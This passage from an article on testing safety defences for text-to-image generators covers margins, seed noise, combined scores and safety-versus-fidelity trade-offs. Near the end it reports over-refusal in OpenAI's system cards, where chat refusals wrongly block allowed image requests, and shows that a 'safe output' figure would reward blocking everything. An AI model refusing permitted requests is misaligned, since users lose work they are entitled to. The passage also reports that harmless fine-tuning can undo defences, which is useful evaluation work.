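| 10,000 | 600 | 400 | below 0.001 | 2.5 points |

The observed loss is 2 points every time. With 100 prompts, the difference is not statistically significant, but the true loss could be as high as 7 points. With 10,000 prompts, the loss is clearly above zero but below 3 points.

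A tester can work out in advance how many prompts a band requires. If the true loss is 2 points and a tenth of the prompts change result, a test needs about 6,200 prompts for an 80% chance of passing a 3-point band. If the true loss is zero, about 690 are enough.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a stricter error rate of 2.5% instead of 5%, which raises the bound for the 1,000 prompts from 3.6 to 4.0 points.

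#### When a higher score is also a warning

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the difference is at least Δ in one direction or the other, and the method passes if the whole confidence interval lies between −Δ and +Δ. *Survival analysis under non-proportional hazards* (2020) explains that the test can use the same one-sided bounds as a non-inferiority test. For the 1,000 prompts, the bounds on the loss are 0.4 and 3.6 points, so the defended model is equivalent to the base model within 5 points.

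Showing non-inferiority is usually enough for a defence, since few users would object to more faithful images. An equivalence test is better for checking a claim that the defence leaves benign images unchanged. On the five prompts resembling nudity, AEGIS raised the average CLIPScore by 6.6%, which is outside a 5% equivalence band. But passing an equivalence test wouldn't prove that the images were unchanged, because two very different pictures can get the same score.

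### Pairing and seed noise

The calculation for the 1,000 prompts assumes that the tester ran the same prompts on both models. If the tester had used a different set of 1,000 prompts for each model and still measured 80% and 78%, the upper bound would be 5.0 points instead of 3.6. Some prompts are harder than others, and pairing prevents that variation from obscuring the effect of the defence.

Using the same seed for both models helps further. If the defence has no effect on a prompt, the two images are identical and the difference is zero. But a defence that changes the model's weights may produce a new composition even from the same starting noise. Some images will then get better or worse by chance, as they would with a new seed.

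To see how much of this is luck, the tester can compare two runs of the base model with different seeds. If the second seed breaks 50 images and repairs 50, then a defence that breaks 60 and repairs 40 has changed no more results than a new seed would. If the second seed breaks only 5 and repairs 5, the defence caused most of the changes.

Zhang and Wan ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same 1,000 captions with three seeds. The average CLIPScore ranged from 25.58 to 25.76, VQAScore from 75.8 to 77.3, and DSGScore (a question-based score similar to TIFA) from 82.6 to 83.9. Even with no defence, changing the seed could therefore look like a loss of 0.7% in CLIPScore, 2.0% in VQAScore or 1.5% in DSGScore.

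Other papers have found the seed less important. *VisualPrompter* (2025) reports negligible variation over five seeds with more than a thousand prompts, and *WISE* (2025) finds that the ranking of generators is stable. Seed noise matters less when the differences between systems are large, so these results don't guarantee that one seed is enough to detect a loss of 1% or 2%.

*SHIFT* (2026) provides enough data for a rough test. Its method erased the cartoon dog Snoopy from a generator, and the researchers measured CLIPScore for five concepts that should have survived, using 80 prompts and nine seeds for each. The last column is calculated from the published averages and standard deviations:

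| Concept | Original | After erasing Snoopy | Loss | Upper bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mickey | 26.72 | 25.46 | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| Legislator | 21.89 | 21.28 | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| SpongeBob | 27.94 | 27.34 | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Dog | 24.70 | 24.36 | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Pikachu | 27.17 | 27.00 | 0.6% | 1.6% |

The paper describes these losses as systematic but small. All five measured losses are below 5%, but the data can't rule out a loss of more than 5% for Mickey. Comparing the two models seed by seed might tighten the bound on Mickey's loss. The bounds cover only variation between seeds, so different prompts could give different results.

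#### Counting prompts, not questions

Treating several images or questions from one prompt as independent evidence is an example of what Krishnamachari calls pseudoreplication. TIFA has about six questions per prompt, so if the answers about an image tended to be all correct or all incorrect, counting them separately would make the standard error 2.5 times too small.

The easiest solution is to calculate one average per prompt and compare those. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a non-inferiority test for grouped data that also accounts for both models being tested on the same groups.

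### Where the margin comes from

Krishnamachari recommends basing the margin on something substantive, such as a service requirement or a known noise level, rather than on a round number. For prompt fidelity, the most relevant basis would be the smallest loss that users notice or mind. A tester could show people unlabeled pairs of images, one from the base model and one from the defended model, and ask which fits the prompt better. The margin would then be the score difference at which people start to prefer the base model's images clearly more often than chance.

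Such a study needs many ratings. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) collected 60 ratings for each of 13 real photographs and 13 images that Stable Diffusion generated from the photographs' captions. When the researchers used only a few of the ratings, Stable Diffusion's images sometimes appeared to match the captions better than the photographs did.

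A margin can also be based on noise, which determines the smallest margin that a test can check but not how much loss users should accept. *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, which is about models that make decisions, sets a margin of 2 points partly because its comparisons can't resolve anything smaller. It also advises anyone for whom a wrong action is especially harmful to use a smaller margin, which would require more data.

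That leaves convention, and 5% is an obvious round number. Zhang and Wan's results suggest that it is too wide for CLIPScore. Stable Diffusion 3 scored only 0.6 to 0.8 points higher than version 1.5 on that metric, which is less than the 1.3 points a 5% band would allow. On VQAScore, it scored about 15 points higher. A defence that made Stable Diffusion 3 as bad at following captions as version 1.5 would stay well within a 5% band on CLIPScore but lower VQAScore by about 16%.

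A search of preprints found no published tolerance band for BLIP scores or AlignScore. Borrowing 5% from another measure would be arbitrary, especially for BLIP's matching probability. A 5% fall from 0.998 requires the difference between the two logits to shrink by 3.3, whereas a 5% fall from 0.50 requires a change of only 0.1. For JailbreakDiffBench's unexplained BLIP scores, 5% would be about a third of the range. Anyone setting a band for these measures will have to start with human comparisons and how much the base model's scores vary between seeds.

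#### Margins chosen after the results

DES lost 3.8% of its CLIPScore in Yousaf and colleagues' test. Someone who already knew this result could choose a 4% margin to make DES pass or a 3% margin to make it fail. *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) notes the general agreement that researchers must set the margin in advance, and that too large a margin makes a claim of non-inferiority or equivalence meaningless.

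Yousaf and colleagues describe the drops that existing defences cause on TIFA as substantial, including DES's 4.7 points. But they call the degradation small on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where their own method, SAGE, lost 3.4 points and a competitor, AlignGuard, lost 3.2. A margin of 4 points would be consistent with both descriptions, but they don't state one.

If nobody set a margin beforehand, the tester can publish the upper bound and let readers compare it with their own limits. The 3.6-point bound is low enough for a developer who can accept a 5-point loss but too high for one who can accept only 3. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops the theory for margins that depend on the data, including methods that give a valid margin for every error rate at once.

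### DiSCO's 4.7% loss

*DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that adds a short suffix to a prompt after a detector flags the first image. A language model proposes words, the generator makes a rough image for each candidate, and the software keeps the candidates whose images look more like safe examples and less like unsafe ones.

To measure the effect on benign content, they applied DiSCO to 100 COCO captions and reported that CLIPScore fell by "only 4.7%". That is an average over four generators. They also tested DiSCO on top of four other defences for Stable Diffusion 1.4:

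| System | CLIPScore without DiSCO | CLIPScore with DiSCO | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 26.5 | 25.1 | 5.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 26.2 | 25.1 | 4.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 26.4 | 25.4 | 3.8% |
| FLUX | 26.4 | 24.9 | 5.7% |
| 1.4 with RECE | 25.7 | 24.9 | 3.1% |
| 1.4 with SAFREE | 25.7 | 24.2 | 5.8% |
| 1.4 with ESD | 25.7 | 24.1 | 6.2% |
| 1.4 with SLD, maximum | 24.5 | 22.7 | 7.3% |

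Only three of the eight losses are within 5%, although the loss for Stable Diffusion 1.4 is so close to the limit that rounding could change whether it passes. The average loss of 4.7% would pass, but a developer who uses FLUX needs to know the loss for that model.

The losses in the last four rows are also measured from a model that has already lost some fidelity. RECE alone lowers the score from 26.5 to 25.7, a loss of 3.0%, and DiSCO then lowers it by another 3.1%. Each loss is within a 5% band, but the combined loss is 6.0%. All four combinations fall outside the band when their losses are measured from the undefended model.

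With only 100 captions, even the smaller losses are uncertain. If the change in CLIPScore varied from caption to caption with a standard deviation of 3 points, the upper bound on the loss for Stable Diffusion 3 would be 1.5 points, or 5.7%, so the test wouldn't show that the loss is below 5%. Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues repeated the test with three seeds and report standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.4 points, but these don't include the variation from choosing other captions.

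On the other hand, the test overstates how much an average user would lose. It added a suffix to every caption, whereas in normal use DiSCO changes a prompt only if the detector flags the image. If the detector flagged images from 2% of benign prompts, the average loss over all benign prompts would be about 0.1%.

For the users whose prompts were changed, the loss could be much larger than average. The researchers found that the suffix occasionally adds something common in the training data, such as the cartoon Minions, which can dominate the picture. Their formal problem definition requires the new prompt to stay close enough in meaning to the original, but the search doesn't enforce this, and they leave that to future work.

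### A 5% band on nine defences

Applying the same 5% band to Yousaf and colleagues' results shows how much the verdict depends on the measure. These are the relative losses of the four defences that pass on at least one measure:

| Defence | CLIPScore | TIFA | GenEval, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| SLD, medium | 3.8% | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| RECE | 1.9% | 2.0% | **7.6%** |
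| DES | 3.8% | **6.2%** | **6.7%** |

Losses in bold are outside the band. The other five defences (STEREO, AdvUnlearn, MACE, Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP) fail on all three measures.

DES passes on CLIPScore and fails on TIFA partly because a 5% limit is looser on CLIPScore. Across these models, a 5% loss on CLIPScore goes with a loss of about 7% on TIFA. A CLIPScore limit as strict as the 5% limit on TIFA would be about 3.6%, and DES would narrowly fail that too.

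Setting the band in points instead of percentages would change the results again. With a 5-point band, DES and RECE would pass on all three measures. Every other defence would also pass on CLIPScore, including Safe-CLIP, which lost 4.2 points on that measure and a fifth of its TIFA score. The relative size of a loss also depends on whether it is measured against correct or wrong answers. DES's 4.7-point loss on TIFA is 6.2% of the base model's correct answers, but it increases wrong answers by 20%.

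These verdicts compare observed averages, so they don't show that the true losses are within the band. Yousaf and colleagues used one seed throughout and didn't publish the per-prompt results needed for a non-inferiority test. TIFA has enough prompts that most of its verdicts would probably hold. If the standard deviation of the loss across prompts is 30 points, the upper bound on SLD's loss is 3.2 points, below the limit of 3.8. The GenEval verdicts are less certain because GenEval has far fewer prompts, and SLD passes by only 0.6 points.

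### Ruined prompts behind a small average

A tolerance band on the average score can hide severe damage to a few prompts. Suppose a defence leaves 95% of benign prompts untouched but lowers the CLIPScore of the other 5% from 26.5 to 15, about the level of an unrecognisable image. The average falls by 0.05 · 11.5 = 0.6 points, or 2.2%. The defence stays well within a 5% band, and would not exceed it until it had damaged more than 11.5% of the prompts this badly.

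Testers can add a second band for the share of prompts that suffer a large loss. For example, they could require that fewer than 1% of prompts become unrecognisable. With 1,000 prompts, they can show this with 95% confidence if they find at most four such failures.

The definition of a large loss has to allow for noise in individual scores. Zhang and Wan raised every pixel value in Stable Diffusion 3's images by 1 out of 255, a change too small to see. CLIPScore changed by 0.74 points per image on average and by 7.3 in the worst case. A rule that no prompt may lose more than 5 points could therefore fail a defence whose images look identical to the base model's. It would be safer to have a person check every prompt with a large drop. The tester should also count how many prompts show such a drop when only the base model's seed changes.

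### Bands for each category

Applying the band to each type of content can also reveal concentrated damage. SAGE and RECE stay within 5% on all eleven TIFA categories. DES fails on eight, with the largest loss on food. SLD passes overall but fails on activities and shapes.

SLD's average loss of 3.9% on GenEval includes a 26% loss on prompts with two objects and an 8% gain on counting. SAGE passes everything else but loses 6.8% on counting. That drop is only 2.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance in a task with around a hundred prompts.

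Small categories have too few questions to show that a loss falls within a narrow band. TIFA has 69 questions about shape, and 5% of the base model's score there amounts to two correct answers. SLD failed because it got four fewer right than the base model. Even if a defence had no net loss, with four right answers becoming wrong and four wrong answers becoming right, the upper bound on its loss would be nearly 7 points, more than twice the limit.

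Checking many categories also increases the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a defence does no damage, and a tester tests for damage in each of eleven independent categories at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 43%.

If a defence must pass a non-inferiority test in every category, the tester doesn't need to correct for the number of categories. A defence whose true loss is outside the band in one category has at most a 5% chance of passing there, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. But requiring a pass in every category makes a good defence more likely to fail. If it has a 90% chance of passing in each of eleven categories, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all of them is only 31%. Raising that to about 90% would require a 99% chance in each category, which would take many more prompts.

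A developer who wants to say which individual categories are intact needs to apply a correction, because with eleven tests some may pass by luck. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% error rate by eleven, which would raise the upper bound from 3.6 to 4.6 points in the example with 60 broken and 40 repaired images. To limit this increase, a tester can choose in advance a few categories where damage seems most likely or would matter most, such as medical images or ordinary swimwear for a defence against nudity, and write enough prompts to test those properly.

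## Reading safety and fidelity together

Testing a defence gives a developer one figure for attack success rate and another for the loss of fidelity on benign prompts. If one defence is better on both, the choice is easy. Otherwise, the developer can compare the figures side by side, plot them as a curve, set a limit on each, or combine them into a single score. These methods can lead to different choices from the same results.

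### AlignGuard's two columns

In *AlignGuard*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a language model to write harmful prompts about 723 concepts and a harmless version of each. They generate images from both, then train the generator further to prefer the harmless image even when the prompt is the harmful one. They train a separate add-on to the model's weights for each of seven categories, such as violence, and merge the seven into one.

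They call the prompt collection CoProV2 and keep part of it for testing. They also test on I2P and on Unsafe Diffusion, a set of 932 prompts written by people. The first three columns show the share of images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged as harmful, and the last two come from COCO captions:

| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | CLIPScore | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 51% | 36% | 52% | 33.52 | 69.77 |
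| SLD | 27% | 19% | 30% | 32.24 | 71.45 |
| UCE | 33% | 30% | 38% | 32.01 | 72.01 |
| ESD-u | 22% | 25% | 21% | 29.61 | 72.98 |
| AlignGuard | 7% | 11% | 16% | 32.32 | 70.96 |

AlignGuard beats the other three defences in every column, so ranking it first doesn't require weighing safety against fidelity. The CoProV2 comparison favours AlignGuard because it was trained on prompts of the same kind. The other methods collapsed when the researchers gave them all 723 concepts, so the researchers gave them only the seven category names. AlignGuard also beats them on I2P and Unsafe Diffusion, which are fairer tests.

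Compared with no defence, AlignGuard cuts the share of images flagged on CoProV2 from 51% to 7% and lowers CLIPScore by 1.2 points, or 3.6%. The 7% may be close to the lowest rate measurable with these detectors, since they also flagged 6% of images for harmless COCO captions. The rates on the other two sets, 11% and 16%, are further above that 6%, so more of those flagged images could be real failures.

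The measured loss on benign prompts depends on the metric and on who runs the test. Lee and colleagues also tested AlignGuard on 3,000 COCO captions and found a similar drop in CLIPScore, 3.4%, but FID rose by 20%, from 32.34 to 38.82, compared with less than 2% in Liu and colleagues' test.

### Curves and limits

Many defences have a strength setting, and a table usually shows one setting for each. Here are two invented defences at three settings, for a base model that gets 80% of benign prompts right:

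| Setting | Defence A: ASR | A: benign prompts right | Defence B: ASR | B: benign prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 79% | 18% | 74% |
| Medium | 15% | 77% | 8% | 70% |
| Strong | 6% | 73% | 3% | 62% |

A's strong setting beats B's medium setting on both safety and fidelity, and A's medium setting beats B's weak one. Comparing only the medium settings would miss this, because B looks safer there and A looks more faithful. If the tester plots all six points, A's curve is better wherever the two overlap. Only B reaches an ASR of 3%, and the data don't show how much fidelity A would lose at that level.

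Liu and colleagues' paper contains part of such a curve, although they don't present it as one. They tried several ways of merging the seven add-ons. Their own method, Co-Merge, gave the table's figures of 7% of images flagged and a CLIPScore of 32.32. Model Soups, which averages the weights, gave 14% and 33.40, almost the base model's CLIPScore, and a slightly better FID than Co-Merge. Co-Merge outperforms the alternatives only on safety, although Liu and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms them. Which is preferable depends on whether halving the flagged images matters more than a point of CLIPScore. If about 6% of images are false alarms in both cases, the real difference in safety is much larger than a factor of two, which would favour Co-Merge.

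Curves take more work to produce for concept erasure because each setting may need its own training run. The developer still has to choose one setting. Choosing it on one set of prompts and reporting results on another keeps a setting that did well by chance from looking better than it is.

A pass rule makes that choice explicit. Suppose a defence must have an ASR of at most 10% and lose at most 8 points on benign prompts. Of the six settings, only A's strong one passes. If the limit on benign loss is 5 points, none passes, so neither defence is good enough. Such a rule prevents excellent fidelity from making up for poor safety, but it doesn't rank the defences that pass.

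Whether a defense passes depends as much on the prompt set as on the limits. If at most 10% of images may be flagged and CLIPScore may fall by at most 5%, AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 1.5 passes on CoProV2 but fails on both prompt sets it wasn't trained on.

### How a single score can favour a weak defence

A combined score always produces a ranking, but the ranking can depend on details that have nothing to do with the defences. In this invented example, safety is 1 minus the ASR. The tester rescales CLIPScore so that the best defence in the comparison gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then takes the harmonic mean of the two:

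combined score = 2 / (1/safety + 1/rescaled CLIPScore)

| Defence | ASR | CLIPScore | Rescaled CLIPScore | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | 26.4 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Strong | 5% | 25.6 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Third | 10% | 25.4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The weak defence gets a much higher combined score because the rescaling turned a CLIPScore difference of 0.8 points into a loss of four-fifths of the rescaled range. If the comparison also included a fourth defence that ruins every image and has a CLIPScore of 16.4, the strong defence's rescaled value would rise to 0.92 and its combined score to 0.93, well above the weak one's 0.75, even though neither defence had changed.

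Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, combine four measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

SPQR = 4 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/Q + 1/R)

S is safety, or 1 minus the share of images that LlavaGuard and NudeNet rate as harmful. P is prompt adherence, the model's CLIPScore divided by that of an undefended Stable Diffusion 3. Q is image quality, measured by rescaling FID between the best and worst methods in the comparison. R is robustness, or how well safety survives further training on harmless data.

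The harmonic mean is low when any one value is very low, even if the others are high. EraseDiff, an erasure method, has S = 0.988, P = 0.593, Q = 0.050 and R = 0.726. The ordinary average of these scores is 0.59, but their harmonic mean, the SPQR, is 0.17. The grey-square generator would also score close to zero because its FID is very poor.

Poor safety doesn't lower SPQR in the same way unless it is extremely poor. Suppose an undefended model produces harmful images for 40% of harmful prompts and scores perfectly on everything else. Its S is 0.60 and its SPQR is 4 / (1/0.60 + 3) = 0.86. MACE and STEREO scored lower in the main comparison, at 0.84 and 0.69, although fewer than 1% of their images were harmful before the extra training. Doubling the weight on safety would put MACE ahead of the undefended model, by 0.69 to 0.63, but STEREO would still be behind at 0.59.

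Alam and colleagues checked whether their ranking depended on such choices by changing the weights, the scale for R, and the rescaling of CLIPScore and FID. The top three stayed the same each time, and the rank correlation with the original order never fell below 0.96. This is reassuring about the eleven defences they compared, but they didn't include an undefended model. They advise readers to look at the four components alongside the total, and not to use the total as a target.

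### Harmless fine-tuning and expired results

People often adapt an open model by training it a little more, for example on medical scans or a company's house style. Alam and colleagues tested whether this undoes a defence even when the new data contain nothing harmful. In their main test, they fine-tuned the whole U-Net in defended versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on about 5,000 captioned COCO images, then ran the harmful prompts again.

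Resistance to adversarial prompts is a poor guide to whether a defence will survive fine-tuning. RECE and UCE survived fine-tuning best, with R values of 0.980 and 0.942, while R fell to 0.383 for STEREO, 0.159 for AdvUnlearn and 0.149 for FMN. Yet in Yousaf and colleagues' tests with adversarial prompts, AdvUnlearn had the lowest average ASR, at 0.4%, compared with 18.1% for RECE.

A developer who checked only the adapted model's quality would probably have been pleased with it. AdvUnlearn's CLIPScore rose by 2.6 points on the 100-point scale, and its FID improved by 57. The CLIPScore gain equals the loss that Yousaf and colleagues measured for AdvUnlearn. The experiments differ, but the match is consistent with fine-tuning having undone the defence and its side effects together. Training on COCO captions could also improve CLIPScore by itself.

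It is hard to tell how many harmful images came back. The paper defines R as

R = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

where Δ is the increase in harmfulness. If nothing changes, Δ is 0 and R is 0.5, yet the paper treats values near 1 as the sign of a stable defence. SalUn had a harmfulness of only 0.2% before fine-tuning, so even a fall to zero could give it an R of at most 0.55. Its published values go up to 1.000. Alam and colleagues must have used a different formula from the printed one, and readers can't convert R back into a share of images. The text also gives RECE's SPQR as 0.608, while the table has 0.956, which is what its four components produce.

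The defences' ranking is more informative than the exact values, but it changes with the new data and the type of training. With captions in Arabic, French, Spanish and Hindi, UCE's average R dropped from 0.942 to 0.571. With LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, STEREO's R was 0.923 instead of 0.383. AdvUnlearn did even worse than before, at 0.087.

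A result for a defended model therefore applies only until someone trains the model further. In a small follow-up, applying the defence again restored 86% of RECE's original safety level, 81% of ESD's and 60% of FMN's.

### SPOT's threshold limits risk, not benign loss

SPOT, Lee and colleagues' prompt rewriter, has a threshold, τ, that sets how much risk the system accepts in an image. It doesn't limit how much fidelity benign prompts may lose, though a developer can mistake it for such a limit.

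The method treats rewriting as projection, which here means moving a risky prompt to the nearest prompt that is safe enough. A language model proposes rewrites c′ of the original prompt c, and the software picks the one with the lowest value of

distance(c, c′) + α · max(risk(c′) − τ, 0)

The distance measures how much the two texts differ in meaning, the risk is the language model's estimate from the text alone, and α sets the weight given to excess risk. If the original prompt is already below τ, the second term is zero and no rewrite improves on it. The generator then produces the image, and a safety model that can process images scores it against the same τ. If the score exceeds τ, the procedure starts again.

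This check passed for 96.4% of prompts. For the other 3.6%, SPOT ran out of attempts and returned its last image, so τ isn't a strict limit even on the safety model's own scale. That scale differs from other judges' scales. In a test without the language model's ranking, the safety model scored only 4.4% of images for 1,000 CoProV2 prompts below 0.05, although Q16 and NudeNet leave about half of the undefended generators' CoProV2 images unflagged.

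SPOT's benign loss is nevertheless small. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, CLIPScore on COCO captions went from 33.42 to 33.36, while flagged images on CoProV2 fell from 51% to 4%. These results come from one operating point, and the method doesn't guarantee similar results at others. Lee and colleagues' plot of flagged images against τ shows an increase at every step from 0.05 to 0.5. Adding the benign loss at each step would show the trade-off between safety and fidelity.

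### Does the trade-off theorem make benign loss unavoidable?

Under Lee and colleagues' inequality, a fall in average unsafety can't exceed the total variation (TV) between the two models' images. This holds as long as scores lie between 0 and 1 and the base model stays fixed as the reference. The proof follows from the definition of TV: for any cut-off t, the share of images that score at least t can't differ between the models by more than TV. Averaging this difference over all cut-offs from 0 to 1 gives the difference in average scores, so that can't exceed TV either.

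Averaging over prompts gives a version for a whole service:

average unsafety(defended) + average TV ≥ average unsafety(base)

If 20 of 1,000 prompts each require a TV of 0.4 and the rest carry no risk, the average TV need only be 0.008, and the images for the other 980 prompts don't have to change. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a defense must reduce fidelity on benign prompts.

It also doesn't establish that a real defence can be so selective. Lee and colleagues' second theorem shows that average unsafety stays at or below τ if every prompt is mapped to a nearby prompt whose true risk is at most τ. Finding such prompts exactly would require knowing the average risk of each one, but SPOT uses a language model's estimate and a check of a single image instead.

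TV also counts changed images whether or not they are worse. If a benign prompt for a swimmer produces an unwanted nude 8% of the time, replacing those images with swimmers in swimsuits gives a TV of up to 0.08 but probably pleases the user.

The inequality does force a loss on benign users in two cases. The first is when the judge makes mistakes. If it gives harmless pictures of chopped tomatoes an average score of 0.30, a defence that has to bring that average down to 0.05 must have a TV of at least 0.25 on this prompt. The second is when people mean different things by the same prompt. An attacker and an innocent user who type the same words get images from the same distribution, so the defence can't change the images for only one of them unless it uses information besides the prompt.

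### OpenAI's tests of its own generators

Companies can measure both sides on a deployed product, including the layers that outsiders can't switch off. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) did so for the image generator built into GPT-4o. One metric, not_unsafe, covers output that violates policy, and the other, not_overrefuse, covers refusals of allowed requests. OpenAI tested the system with its prompt and image filters alone, and then with the chat model also able to refuse. These are the failure rates, calculated by subtracting the published scores from 1:

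| Source of prompts | Unsafe, filters only | Unsafe, with chat refusals | Wrongly refused, filters only | Wrongly refused, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Each row gives two points on a trade-off curve. On the outside testers' prompts, chat refusals cut unsafe output by 1.6 percentage points and raised wrong refusals by 8.5. An equal-weight average of the two scores would be better without the chat refusals. If both rates cover equal numbers of prompts, the refusals are worthwhile only when one unsafe image is at least five times as bad as one wrong refusal. In the real-world scenarios, unsafe output fell and wrong refusals rose by the same 0.3 points, so whether the refusals are worthwhile depends heavily on the prompts.

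Neither metric measures whether a delivered picture matches the request. The closest check in the addendum is whether people in the images have the demographic attributes the prompt implies, as with "the founding fathers". The new generator scored 97% and DALL-E 3 scored 92%, but the check covers one narrow kind of fidelity and doesn't compare the system with and without its defences.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) has more detail on harmful images but nothing comparable on benign requests. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from adversarial prompts, and an automated grader found that 685 violated policy. The filters would have caught 658 of those and missed 27. The card's "safe output" figure of 99.1% counts every image except those 27 as safe, including the blocked ones, so a generator that blocked everything would score 100%.

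The product's two modes also differ in a way that figure doesn't show. The thinking mode, which reasons before it draws, had a safe output rate of 99.2%. But the filters missed 12.5% of its violating images, compared with 3.9% in the standard mode. The totals were nearly equal because the thinking mode produced far fewer violating images before filtering. OpenAI attributes this to training the model to turn adversarial requests into safe ones. Such training could also alter borderline benign requests, as a prompt rewriter can, and a test on adversarial prompts wouldn't show it.

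For version 2.5, in September 2026, OpenAI reported safe images separately from blocked ones and compared the main new model with version 2.0 on the same adversarial prompts. Safe images rose from 75.2% to 77.0%, blocked ones fell from 23.1% to 21.9%, and unsafe images shown fell from 1.64% to 1.09%. Only the first two changes were statistically significant. This card again has no benign prompts, over-refusal rate or fidelity score. The rise in safe images could mean that the new model keeps more of the harmless content in a request or more often draws something other than what was requested.
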